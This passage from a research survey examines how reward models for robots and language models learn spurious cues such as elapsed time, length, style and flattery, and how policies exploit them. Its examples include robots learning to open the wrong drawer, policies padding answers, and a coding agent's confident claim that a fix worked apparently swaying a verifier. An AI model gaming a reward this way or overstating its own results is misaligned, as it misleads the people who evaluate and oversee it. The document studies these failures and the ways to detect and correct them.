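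Suppose a video has 100 frames, i is 60 and k is 20. The new sequence has 80 frames, and its labels rise to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40. If frame 60 shows the robot grasping a cup, the rewound part looks as if the robot let go of the cup and withdrew. The eightieth frame in a sequence can now have a label of 0.80 or 0.40, so the model can no longer predict the label just by counting frames.

ReWiND also limits what its network, a transformer, can learn about position. Transformers usually receive a code with each frame that gives its place in the sequence. They need some information about order to distinguish pushing from pulling, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a network with a code on every frame can "cheat" by predicting progress from the codes. ReWiND therefore adds a code only to the first frame. The network could still estimate how many frames have passed if it averages over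 all the frames so far, because the marked frame makes up one-tenth of the average after ten frames and one-fiftieth after fifty.

Rewinding can also teach a new artifact. Liang and colleagues point out that a real setback, such as a dropped object, happens forward in time, but the training examples are played backward. In a rewound grasp, the gripper lowers the cup to the table and opens, whereas in a real drop, the cup falls while the gripper stays where it is. Rewound water flows back up into the can. Every rewound frame is also an exact copy of an earlier one, which almost never happens in a real recording. A model can fit the falling labels by detecting reversed motion or repeated frames, without learning what it means to lose progress. This resembles the automatically generated paraphrases in FN+, where bad grammar revealed the label.

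Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound sequences are physically impossible, but argue that this should not matter because such sequences will not occur when the robot is learning. Their argument does not address the risk that the model may fail to lower its score for a real drop because the signs of rewinding are missing. How often this happens is unknown, since Liang and colleagues did not include ReWiND among their 27 evaluators. An auditor could compare the model's scores for real drops and rewound grasps that end in similar states.

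TimeRewarder avoids part of this problem by comparing two still frames instead of a sequence. For frames u and v of a T-frame video, the model learns to predict (v − u)/(T − 1), which is negative when the second frame comes from earlier in the video. Two stills show no motion, so the model cannot detect backward playback. When Liu and colleagues removed the reversed pairs from training, policy success fell sharply on two of the simulated tasks shown, pushing with a stick and putting a ball in a basket, because the model scored failed grasps as partial success.

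Neither method can show the model a state that no demonstration contains, such as a fallen shelf if no demonstrator knocked it over. Nie and colleagues make this objection to all training examples built by reversing or repeating frames.

Their alternative uses recordings of real robots in which people and a language model marked stalls, losses and recoveries. The marks do not assign a percentage of progress to the dropped cup, but they establish that the cup on the table represents less progress than the cup in the gripper. Training penalises the reward model if it does not score the later frame lower, while successful demonstrations are still labelled by time. After 30 minutes of practice on three precise insertion tasks, policies trained with this reward succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.8% for Robometer's reward. The method requires human judgement, which ordering by time was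 meant to avoid.

### RynnValue's three defences

*RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also derives its labels from time, but its model predicts the number of seconds left until the task is complete. The model receives eight frames at once and makes a prediction for each. This gives it several ways to predict time without using the content of the scene, and the training procedure is designed to block them.

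1. **Random sampling.** The program picks the eight frames at irregular moments. With evenly spaced frames, the correct answers would fall by the same amount each time, and the model could learn to produce such a pattern for any video.
2. **Order shuffling.** Half of the training sequences are in random order. The other half mostly move forward but jump back with a probability of 0.3 at each step. The model also predicts the time between neighbouring frames, which is negative for a backward jump.
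3. **Value-isolation attention.** A transformer can normally use the internal results of earlier predictions when making later ones, so it could extend the line without looking at the next frame. During training, a mask prevents each prediction from using the others. The mask also keeps later frames from passing on information about earlier predictions.

Huang and colleagues removed one component at a time and tested the result on 976 attempts from six datasets the model had not seen. The table gives the average τₐ for ranking failed, mediocre and successful attempts.

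| Version | Average τₐ |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.704 |
| Without order shuffling | 0.159 |
| With evenly spaced frames | 0.207 |
| Without value-isolation attention | 0.611 |
| Without training to describe and judge the video in words | 0.622 |
| Without predicting the time between frames | 0.578 |

Shuffling and random sampling made by far the largest difference, and neither was enough without the other. A model that relies on position would produce low values, since it predicts that little time is left at the end of every video. The benefit of value isolation is less certain, because the version without it did slightly better than the full model on one of the six datasets and the table compares single checkpoints. Huang and colleagues also turn the mask off when they use the model, because doing so gave higher ranking scores.

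These tests rank whole attempts and do not measure whether the model detects a setback. In RRM-Bench-1K, RynnValue-8B had a much lower VOC than Robometer (0.522 against 0.832) and predicted more of the falls (44% against 26%). But only 16% of its predicted falls were real, compared with 18% for Robometer, so its falling F1 was only slightly higher. The defences made the scores track elapsed time less closely but did not make them a reliable measure of progress on the task.

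Using seconds to completion as the training target also introduces a spurious cue, the robot's speed. A slow robot has more time left than a fast one at the same stage, so the model can learn to score hesitant movement lower even when it does no harm.

### When a policy optimises the score

The effect of a mistake depends on how the policy receives the score. Nie and colleagues reward the change in predicted progress from one step to the next. If the robot drops an object and true progress falls from 0.6 to 0.2, it should lose about 0.4 points, but a score that tracks elapsed time gives it a small bonus instead. ReWiND uses the predicted progress itself as the reward at every step, so a robot can collect points by waiting near the goal. A bonus for finishing discourages this.

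The main result of CriticHack, the study in which a robot learned to open the wrong drawer, used Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, which does not come directly from time labels. Luo and colleagues also tested the training recipe published with Robometer, which rewards predicted progress, subtracts a small penalty at each step, and ends the attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. Robometer learned to predict progress partly from elapsed time in expert demonstrations. With this recipe, the success rate rose 5.7 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures rose 11.1 points. The rule for ending attempts probably contributed to the increase in failures, because in a related experiment it triggered on 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 73% of successes.

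RoboReward-8B had the same effect, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points. The problem also appeared on a real robot. In 120 trials per reward, policies trained in simulation on Robometer's success estimate opened the wrong drawer and failed the task 24.2% of the time. The rate was 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's measure of completion and 8.3% before either kind of training.

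Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy. Under the best policy, the probability of each attempt is then proportional to its initial probability times exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward. When β is large, so that the policy changes little, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all attempts.

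Robometer gave the initial policy's successes an average reward of 0.64, its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all its attempts 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt earned the average reward for its outcome and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17.2% to about 30% of attempts, and wrong-drawer failures from 14.1% to about 23%. In the trained policies, successes made up 27% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures 25%. Training with a reward model that scores successes slightly above wrong-drawer failures can therefore make both more common, because most other attempts achieve so little.

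In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a similar decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube was there. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that the robot would learn to stack the decoy only when it was in the favoured position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts when the decoy was in that position, and fell from 18% to zero when the two cubes were swapped.

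This suggests a check that requires no policy training. Researchers run the initial policy, label the outcomes, and compare the average reward for each type of failure with the average for the attempts that failure could replace. The check used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. It gave the right prediction in all nine of the researchers' studies, including seven where they made the prediction before training. But it covers only failures that someone has thought to label and that the initial policy already produces, so it would miss any new way of looking successful that emerges during training.

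## Length and style in machine-ranked text and agent transcripts

A language model's answer is also a trajectory, in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). When the model works as an agent with tools, the trajectory is a transcript that also contains its commands and their output. An Atari reward model scores every step, so longer games can get a higher total just because more scores are added up. A reward model for text usually gives one score to the complete answer, so it favours long answers only if it learns to from the training pairs. It can easily learn this from automatically ordered pairs, because a setup that produces better answers often produces longer and tidier ones as well.

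### Ranking by model size and prompt

One rule ranks answers by the model and prompt behind them. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, took LLaMA models that had no training as assistants and showed them a few sample conversations before each question. Their rule places larger models above smaller ones, more samples above fewer, and better samples above worse. Five setups answered each of about 10,000 questions, and the rule ranked the answers in this order:

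1. 30 billion parameters, three "Faithful" samples
2. 30 billion parameters, five "HHH" samples (for helpful, honest and harmless)
3. 13 billion parameters, three HHH samples
4. 7 billion parameters, three HHH samples
5. 7 billion parameters, one HHH sample

Kim and colleagues wrote the Faithful samples to encourage longer answers with more attention to format. When a user asks whether salt matters in cooking spaghetti, the assistant in the Faithful sample gives a numbered list of reasons, while the one in the HHH sample asks what the user means. Four of the ten possible pairings compare a Faithful answer with an HHH one, so a reward model could order many of those pairs by length and formatting.

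To check the rule, the researchers had GPT-4 compare each setup with Alpaca, an existing assistant model, 160 times. They showed it every pair of answers in both orders because it tends to favour the first. Larger models won more often, but the samples mattered more than size. The 7-billion-parameter model with Faithful samples won 52 times, while the 30-billion-parameter model with HHH samples won 39 times. This supports ranking Faithful answers first only if GPT-4 was responding to their content rather than their length or format.

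Kim and colleagues knew that length could become a cue. They discarded answers that contained phrases such as "I don't know", and they kept a pair only if the higher-ranked answer was longer than the other or longer than M − S/2, where M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of all five answers to the question. If the answers have 100, 200, 300, 400 and 900 characters, the threshold is about 240. A pair that ranks the 200-character answer above the 300-character one is discarded because it fails both conditions, but a pair that ranks the 300-character answer above the 900-character one is kept because 300 exceeds the threshold.

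They describe this filter as avoiding a length bias, but its length condition removes only pairs in which the higher-ranked answer is no longer than the other. The filter can therefore only raise the share of pairs in which the longer answer wins, though it does less harm than keeping only such pairs. A second filter kept a pair only if a reward model trained on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website, agreed with the order. This could add to the bias if that model also favoured long answers.

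On a set of human comparisons, the resulting reward model was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 59.4% for always picking the longer answer. Without the phrase and length filter, its accuracy was 55.5%. These figures do not show that the filter prevents length bias, although Kim and colleagues take them as evidence that it does. People preferred the longer answer in most of these pairs, so a stronger preference for length could have raised the score. A model that got 90% of those pairs right and only 29% of the others would also score 65.2%. Measuring accuracy on the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer would settle the question.

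### Contrasting prompts

A single model can also produce both answers. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) added a short description to the prompt just before the assistant's reply, such as "giving a helpful response" for one answer and "giving an unhelpful response" for the other, and automatically labeled the first answer as better. It kept the wording of the two prompts as similar as possible so that the answers would differ mainly in the intended quality.

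Similar prompts can still lead to answers of different lengths, since an easy way to be unhelpful is to say little. The cleaning steps that Yang and colleagues list deal with answers that do not end properly, but do not check length. During training for harmlessness, the policy quickly learned to raise its reward by starting most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many mentions of politeness from the prompts, although they considered such openings a real, if trivial, improvement in harmlessness.

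The method may introduce another cue. To sharpen the contrast, Yang and colleagues attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns, so a prompt for a helpful reply labels the previous replies unhelpful. The preferred answer may therefore differ in style from the conversation so far, and a reward model could learn to reward the difference itself.

Labels assigned according to the prompt can also be wrong. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the supposedly better answer may be worse, because a model may misunderstand its instructions and sampling is random. The paper's method therefore also has the model score both answers.

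### Machine judges

A machine judge compares two answers to the same prompt, usually from the same model. The answers then don't differ systematically in origin, so any spurious cue has to come from the judge's own preferences. Yang and colleagues tested this approach as a baseline, with LLaMA models as judges. On harmlessness, a reward model trained on the 7-billion-parameter judge's labels agreed with people only 35.6% of the time, worse than guessing. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model, when asked which answer is "less harmful", may pick the more harmful one because the question contains the word "harmful".

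Yang and colleagues tried to control tone in their instructions to the judge, for instance by telling it to avoid answers that were too "preachy". When they gave a 30-billion-parameter judge some worked examples, agreement rose to 57.0%, but the policy trained on its labels gave nearly the same evasive reply to many prompts. When a user mentioned flying from Los Angeles to Atlanta, the policy apologised, said it was not sure how to help, and offered to ask some questions. Yang and colleagues suspect this happened because the worked examples were only about avoiding harm.

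The judges also relabeled the answers from the contrasting prompts. With the 7-billion-parameter model, training on the original labels produced a much better policy, and GPT-4 rated its answers more helpful 86% of the time. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of label worked about equally well. The quality of a judge's labels therefore depends heavily on its ability, and today's judges are far more capable than these.

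### How much of the reward gain came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets, one ordered by machine and two labeled by people, and then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on each model's scores. Answers grew longer in all three cases. The average length rose from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, the machine-ordered dataset.

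To estimate how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token length ranges. They then averaged the reward gains within these groups, weighting each group by its number of answers. On WebGPT, the overall gain was 0.82, but the average gain among answers of similar length was only 0.02, or about 2% of the overall gain. The table also shows how strongly each reward model's scores correlated with length before and after the researchers balanced the training data.

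| Dataset | Source of labels | Longer answer preferred | Share of gain not explained by length | Correlation with length | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human comparisons | 55.7% | 2% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange | Users' upvotes | 59.6% | 53% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | Contrasting prompts | 63.1% | 27% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The estimate is rough where few answers from before and after training have similar lengths, as on WebGPT. When Singhal and colleagues kept the policy closer to its starting point, the unexplained share was 15% on WebGPT and 19% on RLCD. The Stack Exchange figure partly reflects the setup, since answers there were already close to the length limit before training. A gain that goes with length may still be useful, because a longer answer can contain more useful information.

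Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards only closeness to a target length. On RLCD, simulated annotators based on OpenAI's models preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 64% of the time, compared with 63% for the policy trained on the learned reward. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a win rate of only 52%, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's, so training on length must have changed something besides length. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers.

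The last column shows the most important result for automatic ordering. Balancing discarded pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, by similar amounts. This removed the correlation with length on the two human-labeled datasets but barely changed it on RLCD. Length no longer predicted the label, so the reward model was probably using something that correlates with length, such as a willingness to elaborate. That could be another trace of the "helpful" prompt or a real part of helpfulness, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Padding finished answers with text that adds nothing would test for a preference for length alone.

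RLCD's labels seem easier to predict than human preferences. Singhal and colleagues' reward model ordered 80% of RLCD pairs as labelled. Yang and colleagues' own reward models for helpfulness agreed with people on 64 to 67% of human-labelled pairs, not far above the 59.4% that Kim and colleagues got on similar data by picking the longer answer. The 80% reflects how well a model can recognise which prompt produced an answer. But the human-labelled pairs may be closer in quality, which would make them harder to order, so traces of the prompt may not explain the whole gap.

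### Format and tone in newer reward models

The newer measurements come mostly from reward models trained on human labels, so they are only indirect evidence about machine-ordered data. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained standard reward models on human preferences and tested them on RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs, the same style as the incorrect answer in the normal pairs, and the plainer style in the hard pairs.

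| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |

The 4B model did worse than guessing on the hard pairs, where the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style. Its odds of choosing the correct answer were 0.7 to 1 on those pairs, about 2.9 to 1 when the styles matched, and 10.5 to 1 on the easy pairs, where the correct answer had the more elaborate style. Style therefore changed the odds by a factor of about four, more than correctness did. The gap between easy and hard pairs is easier to interpret here than in an automatic ranking because the benchmark's labels do not depend on style.

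Tone can also be a cue. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes how a reward model can learn to favour flattery if most of the preferred answers in its training data agree with the user. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists length and an overly agreeable tone as common cues. Both papers propose fixes, as do *DynaCF* and *RRM*.

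Not every reward model favours longer answers. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a model built to give meaningful scores to unfinished answers rated five replies to a question about the capital of Italy. "Rome" scored highest, above "It is Rome" and a reply that correctly added the city's nickname. This is a single question with a one-word answer, so the result may not hold more generally.

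### Scoring an answer without its question

A close counterpart to the hypothesis-only baseline for text is to score the answer without the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to reward models for mathematics. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. In other tests, the reward model received the question from a different problem. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks, with 16 solutions per problem in the first two rows and 8 in the others.

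| Solutions from | Reward model | One solution, no selection | Question shown | Question withheld | Wrong question shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Skywork, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Skywork, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama, scores the outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

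The reward models kept 71 to 93% of the improvement from selection when they were not shown the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models score solutions on whether they are coherent rather than on whether they answer the question.

The last column complicates this conclusion. When given the wrong question, three of the four reward models lost nearly all the benefit of selection or did worse than no selection, so they must have been using the question when given the right one. In a separate test, changing the numbers in the question affected the scores even more than replacing the question did.

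A solution tends to repeat the facts of its problem. If it begins by subtracting 5 apples from Tom's original 12, a reader can guess most of the question and check the arithmetic. A reward model's success without the question therefore isn't evidence of a spurious cue. Similarly, a natural language inference model that sees only the hypothesis, without the premise, could legitimately use the fact that experts are sentient.

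This test used existing reward models, whereas the hypothesis-only baseline trains new ones on answers alone. The existing models had not been trained on answers alone, which could have explained a poor result but not a good one. The answers must therefore contain enough information to choose between them. These models learned from correctness labels, so the results are again indirect evidence about rankings by origin.

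For RLCD or a ranking by model size, an auditor could train one reward model on answers alone and another on answers with their prompts. If the two did equally well, the ranking would do little to train a reward model to check whether an answer fits its prompt. Yang and colleagues found that a policy trained on such a reward often gave replies unrelated to the conversation when their prompts asked only for harmlessness.

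*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports a related test that compares prompts with one another, using human ratings of four answers to each of 378 prompts. When reward models were given the prompts, their average score for each prompt's answers correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the model. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same general instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Answers to the same original prompt still tended to get similar scores, perhaps because they shared a topic or style, but those scores no longer indicated which prompts had received good answers.

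This does not contradict Xu and colleagues, who compared solutions to the same problem. Ranking losses compare only answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Similarly, pairs of equally long game snippets give no information about a constant reward per step. The constant does not affect which answer a reward model picks as the best for a prompt, but it can do harm when someone uses the scores to filter training data from many prompts, because the filter may select the prompts that the model happens to score highly.

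### Verifiers of coding agents

An agent's transcript contains both its work and its comments on that work. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, studied this mixture with a verifier, a reward model that estimates whether an attempt succeeded. Their agent tried to fix reported bugs in real software. It made 26 attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a standard benchmark, and the verifier chose one attempt per problem. Each transcript included the agent's comments, its commands, their output, and the final patch (the change to the code). The researchers trained the verifier on correct and incorrect attempts to answer yes or no, and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score.

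They then trained new verifiers with parts of the transcript withheld, which makes this a true partial-input test. The middle row of the original table has an abbreviated label that most likely means the transcript without the agent's comments.

| Input to the verifier | Attempts judged correctly | Problems solved by the chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript and patch | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Transcript without comments (probable meaning) | 68.8% | 41.4% |
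| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

A single attempt solved 34.4% of the problems, and a perfect verifier would have raised that to 64.4%. The full verifier added 8.4 points, while the patch-only verifier added 3.2. Jain and colleagues find this gap surprising because the patch alone determines whether the bug is fixed. They conclude that the full verifier relies heavily on other features, such as the agent's comments.

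But a transcript also contains real evidence about the patch that a careful human reviewer would want to see, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug and the results of the tests it ran afterwards. If the middle row means what it seems to, removing the comments lowered the score by only 1.4 points, or about seven problems, so most of the transcript's benefit came from the commands and their output.

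However, removing the comments accounted for most of the drop in the other measure, the share of attempts judged correctly. That share also depends on recognising which problems are easy, whereas choosing an attempt only requires comparing attempts at the same problem. The comments may help more with recognising easy problems.

None of these verifiers received the transcript with only the patch removed. Such a test would be hard to interpret because the agent's editing commands contain the same code changes.

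Jain and colleagues also looked at which passages the verifier weighted most heavily internally. In one failed attempt that it judged correct, the top two passages were both the agent's own claims. One was a closing summary that listed the issue as reproduced and the fix as done, and the other opened with the claim that the fix worked. Such commentary could plausibly mislead a verifier, but a network can give a passage a lot of internal weight without the passage changing its answer. Contrast pairs would test this more directly. An auditor could rewrite the comments in a confident or a doubtful tone, leave the commands, output and patch unchanged, and measure how far the score moves.

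Judging attempts by running their code leaves out the agent's commentary. Jain and colleagues trained a second agent to write tests for each bug. Choosing attempts by these tests and the software's existing ones solved 43.7% of the problems. For most problems, however, fewer than a fifth of the new tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked incorrect ones, and a few tests passed incorrect patches but failed correct ones.

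The researchers combined the two methods by keeping the attempts with the highest verifier scores, ranking those by the tests, and using the verifier scores to break ties. This solved 51.0% of the problems, more than either method alone. The verifier's scores therefore contained information that the test results did not, although some of it could have come from how the agent described its work.

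## Removing spurious cues from data and reward models

Once an audit has found a spurious cue, the next step is to train a reward model that ignores it. No-op demonstrations, masks, TRAIL's early-frame constraint, shuffling and rewinding each target one known kind of cue. More general methods all need some information that separates the cue from quality.

### When a cue and quality never part

Suppose each trajectory has a quality q and a cue c, and the two trajectories in every training pair differ by the same amount in both. The table shows three possible reward models and the probability each assigns to the better trajectory.

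| Reward | Training pair: better one is 2 higher in quality and 2 higher in the cue | New pair: better one is 2 higher in quality and 2 lower in the cue |
|---|---|---|
| q | 88% | 88% |
| c | 88% | 12% |
| (q + c)/2 | 88% | 50% |

All three rewards have the same loss on the training pair, as does any reward aq + bc with a + b = 1. More pairs of this kind cannot favour the right one, so which reward the network learns depends on other things, such as how easily it can compute each feature from the pixels. The proof in *RRM* uses the same idea. If one feature is a linear function of the other, weight can move between them without changing any predicted preference.

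If the cue and quality sometimes disagree, and the labels follow quality, enough data will identify the right reward, though it may take a lot if the two are highly correlated. In linear regression, a correlation of ρ between two features multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 5 when ρ is 0.9 and 50 when ρ is 0.99.

An automatic ordering rule creates a harder problem, because its labels depend on the setting that produced the trajectories. Suppose the gap in noise level between two rollouts decides the label, and their differences in quality and jerkiness each equal that gap plus independent random variation of the same size. If the variation is normally distributed, quality and jerkiness are equally good evidence of the gap, so the best predictor of the label weights them equally. A reward model trained on unlimited data would therefore still give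 half its weight to jerkiness, even though the two features often disagree. Correcting this requires labels that depend on quality, or some other knowledge of which feature matters.

### The assumptions needed to recover a reward

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* sets out conditions under which a model fitted to recorded comparisons will correctly predict preferences between new texts:

- **Consistency.** The recorded label is the preference the judge would have for that pair.
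- **No confounding.** No hidden factor influences both which pairs a judge sees and which answer the judge prefers. Medical experts break this condition if they ask more technical questions than other users and also like more technical answers.
- **Latent sufficiency.** A limited set of features captures everything about a text that affects its reward.
- **Latent positivity.** Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data.

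A noise ranking violates the second condition by design, because the noise level is such a factor. The two-feature example violates the fourth. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and according to the paper, data from several environments can sometimes make up for a condition that isn't met.

The paper also measured the effect of strong but imperfect correlation. It used language-model answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following. When the two scores were uncorrelated in training, the reward model ordered 64.5% of pairs correctly in test data where they were negatively correlated. When the training correlation was 0.9, accuracy on such data fell to 57.8%. On test data like the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary held-out test would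 have missed most of the drop.

A second experiment removed the overlap completely. Some labels judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and each objective had its own kind of prompt. Three reward models then scored just under 55% when the researchers swapped the prompts. One of them had an adversarial component meant to discard information about the kind of prompt. That component helped considerably when training included some mismatched examples, but it could not replace them.

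### Matching and filtering pairs

The simplest way to remove a cue is to discard pairs until it no longer predicts the label. In the invented audit of 1,000 pairs, the ordering rule ranked the longer trajectory higher in 860 pairs and lower in 140. An auditor could keep those 140 and a random 140 of the other 860. Length would then no longer predict the label, but the auditor would lose 720 pairs. The share of wrong labels would also rise from 5% to about 16%, because the rule mislabeled 45 of the 140 pairs in which it ranked the longer trajectory lower. Keeping every pair and giving these 140 about six times the weight raises the share of errors just as much. When an automatic rule does the ranking, the pairs that go against the cue therefore need fresh labels before anyone discards or reweights pairs to remove it.

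Balancing training pairs on one cue leaves related cues in place. When Singhal and colleagues balanced RLCD's training pairs by length, the reward model's scores still correlated with length almost as strongly as before.

Adversarial filtering can remove spurious cues without anyone having to identify them first. AFLite, one such algorithm, represents each example as a list of numbers from a pretrained network. It repeatedly trains linear classifiers on random subsets of the dataset and records how often they label each held-out example correctly. It then removes the most predictable examples and repeats the process on the rest. For ranked pairs of trajectories, the classifiers could take the difference between the two trajectories' representations as input.

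AFLite has been tested on language and image datasets. On ranked trajectories, the filter would remove pairs that are easy because one trajectory is plainly better, along with pairs that are easy because of a spurious cue. It would also tend to keep mislabelled pairs, because their labels are hard to predict.

### Adding pairs that separate the cue from quality

Another approach is to add examples in which the cue does not match quality. In counterfactual augmentation, which Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced for film reviews and language inference, people make small edits to a training example so that its correct label changes. The edited examples resemble contrast sets, but the model trains on them. Any cue that the editor leaves alone now appears with both labels. In a simulator, a researcher could do something similar by replaying a successful attempt up to its last few steps, then making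 it fail without changing its length. The editing takes work, and careless edits can introduce a new cue.

*RRM* creates new pairs by recombining prompts and answers from different examples, without editing the text. An answer written for the prompt counts as better than one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts count as tied. Suppose the preferred answers in a dataset often use bold type. For a question about one computing abbreviation, the plain answer that originally lost now ranks above a bold answer about a different abbreviation. Bold type therefore appears more often in losing answers, as does any other feature that does not depend on the prompt.

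Each original example yields 14 new ones, of which eight have a winner and six are ties. The researchers took a random half of the new examples and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This enlarged the training set from about 700,000 examples to 2.4 million.

Average accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain was largest on difficult chat prompts, from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers also used each reward model to label answers for training a policy. The policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% with the ordinary reward model to 52.5% with the repaired one, and its average answer shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723.

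*RRM* also presents a proof that the extra examples remove any causal effect of prompt-independent features on the label. The proof holds for the causal diagram but does not guarantee anything about a trained network. Because the original pairs remain in the training set, the network could learn to ignore length when an answer is off topic and still prefer the longer of two relevant answers. The method also needs prompts, so it has no obvious equivalent for an Atari game, where every trajectory attempts the same task.

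### Training on ties

A tie can be more informative if both trajectories are relevant and equally good but differ in the cue. Training includes the pair in both orders. If the reward model's score difference is m, the combined loss is

ln(1 + e^−m) + ln(1 + e^m).

The loss is smallest, about 1.39, when the score difference m is 0, and rises to 2.25 at m = 2. Quality contributes nothing to the score difference in a tied pair, so training reduces the loss by reducing the effect of whatever else differs. This can suppress cues that no one has named, provided they differ within the tied pairs. Ordinary pairs are still necessary, because a reward model that gave everything the same score would fit the ties perfectly.

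The 200 completed attempts with added waiting time, suggested earlier as a test for length, could serve as ties in training. The auditor would then need different edits for the final test. Two rollouts with the same noise level would make a poor tie, because they would show similar traces of noise and could still differ in quality.

*RRM*'s ties are easier to produce but less direct, since both answers are off topic. Leaving them out lowered the policy's length-corrected win rate from 52.5% to 51.7% and raised its score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, from 8.31 to 8.44 out of 10, so these ties contributed little.

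### Choosing which trajectories to compare

Some recorded datasets already contain trajectories that separate the cue from quality, but randomly chosen comparisons rarely include them. In the grid world where an agent carries a glass of water, a useful trajectory would show the agent stopping in the wrong place and the water settling anyway. IMPEC, the method in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, looks for such trajectories.

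1. Train a reward network that keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single set.
2. Choose the trajectory whose place in the ranking would reduce the uncertainty about the weights the most.
3. Have the judge compare it with trajectories already in a sorted list until its place is clear. Equally good trajectories share a place.
4. Add every comparison that the sorted list implies. A list of 30 trajectories contains up to 435 pairs, many more than the judge has compared directly.

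Across all six tasks, including the lava task described earlier, policies trained on IMPEC's rewards had higher average returns than those trained on a standard learned reward, though the gain was negligible on the hardest task. The p-values were 0.10 or lower on four tasks and 0.26 and 0.37 on the other two. In a further test with 25 runs of each method, IMPEC failed in two runs and the standard method failed in six. The standard method became about as consistent as IMPEC when it had 1,500 comparisons, five times IMPEC's total of 300. More data can therefore help when the cue doesn't always match quality.

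IMPEC does not collect new trajectories, so it cannot find a separation that the recordings lack. It is also sensitive to wrong answers from the judge, because one misplaced trajectory generates many wrong comparisons. And the judge has to assess quality, because if the answers came from a noise ranking, IMPEC would receive the same flawed labels however carefully it chose its questions.

### Product-of-experts training

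Other methods leave the pairs alone and change how the reward model learns from them. Product-of-experts training pairs the main reward model with a cue-only one, called the bias expert. Let m be the main model's score difference between the winner and the loser, and b the bias expert's. Multiplying their probabilities for each order and rescaling them to sum to one gives

P(recorded order) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m + b))).

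Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, so the gradient with respect to m has magnitude 1 − P. When the bias expert already predicts the recorded order, P is high and the main model learns little from the pair.

Suppose length alone predicts 90% of a ranking. The bias expert gives b = ln 9 (about 2.2) when the longer trajectory won and about −2.2 when it lost. The main model is untrained, so m = 0.

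| Pair | Push in ordinary training | Push with the bias expert |
|---|---|---|
| Longer trajectory won (easy) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Shorter trajectory won (hard) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In an example with nine easy pairs and one hard one, every winner is one unit better in quality. The winner is one unit longer in the easy pairs and one unit shorter in the hard pair. The main model's score is a weighted sum of quality and length, and the learning rate is 0.1. In ordinary training, the first update adds 0.50 to the quality weight and 0.40 to the length weight. With the bias expert, it adds 0.18 to the quality weight and nothing to the length weight.

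The example also shows two limits of the method. If length predicted every pair, the bias expert would predict every label with near certainty, and the main model would learn almost nothing. The hard pairs also have nine times the influence of the easy ones, so the rule's mistakes among them do more damage.

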